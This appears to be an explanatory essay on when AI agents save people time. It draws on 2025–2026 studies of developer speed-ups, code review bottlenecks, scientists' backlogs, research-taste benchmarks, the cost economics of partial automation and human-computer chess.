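The slowdown is weak evidence. The study's percentages imply that only about 12 of the 48 workflows involved AI, and that in about three of those someone handed over the whole task. Nobody assigned people to these methods at random, and the researchers suspect that people who handed over the whole task knew less about the work. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind those of late 2026.

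### When handing over a task saves time

A fast agent can still slow people down. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12 minutes. If the person then needs 106 minutes to find and fix the agent's mistakes, the job takes 118 minutes in total.

Let *h* be the time she needs to do the task herself, *c* the time she needs to check the agent's work, and *s* the chance that the work is good enough. If she has to start again whenever it isn't, she spends *c* + (1 − *s*)*h* on average, so the agent saves her time only when:

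*c* < *s* × *h*

If an agent succeeds half the time on a task that would take a person 100 minutes, it is worth using if she can check the result in less than 50 minutes. This limit is slightly too strict, because she can often reuse part of a failed attempt.

AI agents' success rates on whole projects have risen quickly but were still low in the latest results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Judges compared the agents' work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent's work was at least as good on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. At that rate, trying the agent first on a ten-hour project saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than about 95 minutes. A person may easily check a logo in that time but be unable to check a set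 of accounts.

People still need to check the work of newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Dividing a task between a person and an agent can help more than handing over the whole task. In the 2025 comparison, one agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files for it, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7 per cent faster than a person working alone. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents the steps that a program can do reliably and leaving the rest to people. However, they only demonstrated this on a task where they already knew why the agent had failed. An organisation usually has to find out which steps its agents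 fail at, and those steps may change with the next model.

### Software developers in 2026

Programmers have used agents more than most workers, but it has become difficult to measure how much time agents save them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, followed up a trial from early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. In the new trial, which began in August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

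| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Either result from the second trial could be due to chance, and METR considers both unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't tell by how much.

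One way round this problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without it. The task also had an obvious measure of success, which makes it easier for an agent to check whether what it tried worked.

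Even when AI makes people faster, the value an organisation gains can be smaller than the increase in speed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but she would never have bothered to build it by hand. Both figures may be too high. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in the survey.

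### More code than colleagues can review

Extra code is useful only once it works in a finished product, and in most companies a colleague has to review it first. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies introduced agents, their programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more changes for review. Finished work didn't clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

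Review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. In the queueing formula used for the loan officer, 23 per cent more files would raise average turnaround from 2.5 hours to about 31 for someone who is busy 80 per cent of the time. Companies chose when to adopt agents, so other differences between them could have affected the results. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal and security approval took, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. They also looked for signs that programmers had moved on to bigger pieces of work, and found none.

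The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because AI models made them. But a colleague who could review code four times as fast as she could write it would need more than six hours to review one such day's work.

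A team can respond by relying on automated tests instead of reading every change. Its programmers then spend more time deciding what the software must do and how to test that it does. This is reasonable when faults show up quickly and the team can reverse a change. It is riskier for a lender whose agent rewrites the code that matches applicants to court records. Suppose the new version compares names but not dates of birth. It will pass every test if nobody thought to include two people with the same name, and the lender may wrongly refuse thousands of people before anyone notices. The lender could let agents change the colours on its website without review and still have a programmer read any change to the matching code.

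### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists have a similar bottleneck, though their slow step is often an experiment. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one.

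Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted heavy users of AI. Google, which sells AI, also took part in the study.

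A backlog grows when AI speeds up one stage of research much more than the next. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, leaving two untested. If AI helps them think of 20 and test nine, 11 are left untested each month. The laboratory gets one more result a month, and its scientists have to reject more ideas without testing them.

How fast a field can clear its backlog depends on how it checks results. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built AI-run virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question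 for science funders.

Scientists don't check every answer AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. Following up more often on those requests would be a sensible way to divide their attention, but the messages can't show how many mistakes the scientists missed, or how often they checked an answer without asking ChatGPT about it.

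### Choosing what to work on

When a laboratory can test only nine of its 20 ideas, it matters a great deal who picks the nine. Researchers often call the ability to pick well "taste". Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test includes only pairs they felt strongly about. The team estimates that another human expert would agree with these judgements 77 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

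AI agents probably do better when they can measure their success, because they can try a method, look at the score and try another. In TASTE, by contrast, a model has to judge a proposal before anyone has carried it out.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared how well people and AI design experiments when there is such a target. They gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so that only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them could affect the result. Everyone had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers then calculated:

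compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score/chip time the model needs to reach it

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the better human attempt at each task, so it would typically take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. The experts also could not use AI to design their experiments, so the test doesn't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat the model alone.

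Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gave AI agents the research published up to 2025 in four areas of computer science. It then compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that researchers later pursued, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. By this measure, the agents' taste fell well short of the human community's. But the test rewards similarity to what people did, so an agent with a better idea than anyone in the field would also lose marks.

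TASTE has the same limitation. It scores models by their agreement with experts, so it couldn't show that a model was a better judge than the experts. Nobody knows yet which of the proposals would have worked. The evidence for human judgement is therefore weakest in the kind of work where people still seem to be ahead. For now, it makes sense to let agents pursue measurable goals and have people choose the goals, but with less confidence in people's judgement than a 17-point gap might suggest.

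### Why automating part of a task can be cheaper

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that companies often spend least when AI does part of a task and people do the rest. Each further gain in a model's accuracy requires much more data and computing power, so at some point the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves.

A formula much simpler than theirs shows how this works. Suppose a lender pays $1,000,000 a year for people to check documents, and a system that leaves a share *x* of this work to people costs $10,000/*x*. The total cost is:

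10,000/*x* + 1,000,000*x*

| Share left to people | Cost of AI | Cost of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |

The lender does best if it leaves a tenth of the work to people. Automating nearly all of it would cost five times as much, which is slightly more than using no AI.

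Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that involve interpreting images, and used a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurately each task has to be done. If every company paid for its own system, the work worth automating would account for only about 11 per cent of the wages paid for these tasks, and companies would mostly automate only part of each task.

This result depends heavily on how much each lender pays for the AI. If 100 identical lenders shared the system in the example, each would pay only $100/*x*. They would then leave 1 per cent of the work to people, at a total cost of $20,000 each. A hundredfold fall in the price of AI would have the same effect. The paper also finds that when many companies share a system, far more work becomes worth automating, and the AI usually takes over the large majority of each task. It still describes partial automation as often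 the long-run outcome. That may be true in the sense that people still do some of the work, but a person who does 1 per cent of a job is barely collaborating with the AI.

The model also assumes that an AI's partial answer saves people a predictable amount of time. It uses entropy, a quantity from information theory, to measure the uncertainty the AI leaves. If a document could equally well be any of eight types, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the AI narrows this to two types, 1 bit is left, and a person should need about a third of the time. But a person who doesn't trust the AI will consider all eight types. In the experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions took slightly longer than those who didn't.

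Checking can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the lender's staff have to look over all of the AI's work to find the tenth that needs them, and this takes a fifth of their original time. Checking then adds $200,000, which brings the cost of partial automation to $400,000. A system reliable enough to run without checks would be cheaper at any price below $400,000, but if checking were free, it would have to cost less than $200,000. Partial automation is therefore most attractive when the AI can identify which cases to pass to staff, as in selective automation.

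Finally, the estimates come from image recognition, where companies often have to pay to train their own model. A company avoids that cost if a general AI system already reads payslips well enough. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models too, because extra spending on those also brings smaller and smaller improvements, but the 11 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work.

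### What happened to human-computer chess

Chess players have worked with computers long enough to show how the human contribution can shrink. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played Veselin Topalov in a match where both used computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers prevented tactical blunders, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

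In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their machines to examine the right positions deeply. People still made a difference, but more by managing the computers than by playing chess well.

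Chess programs have since become far stronger. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may consult any program they like. There are still human world champions, but the great majority of games in recent finals have ended in draws. One explanation is that people now add very little to what the programs find. Another is that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, so even a useful human contribution would rarely change the result. These explanations are hard to tell apart because if a person with a program drew 95 of 100 games against the same program alone, won four and lost one, the difference could easily be luck.

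Even the best programs would leave more for people to decide in lending than in chess, where the rules define winning. An agent might correctly predict that an applicant will repay her loan, but that she will have to leave her house unheated all winter to do it. The lender would make a profit, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should lend her the money.
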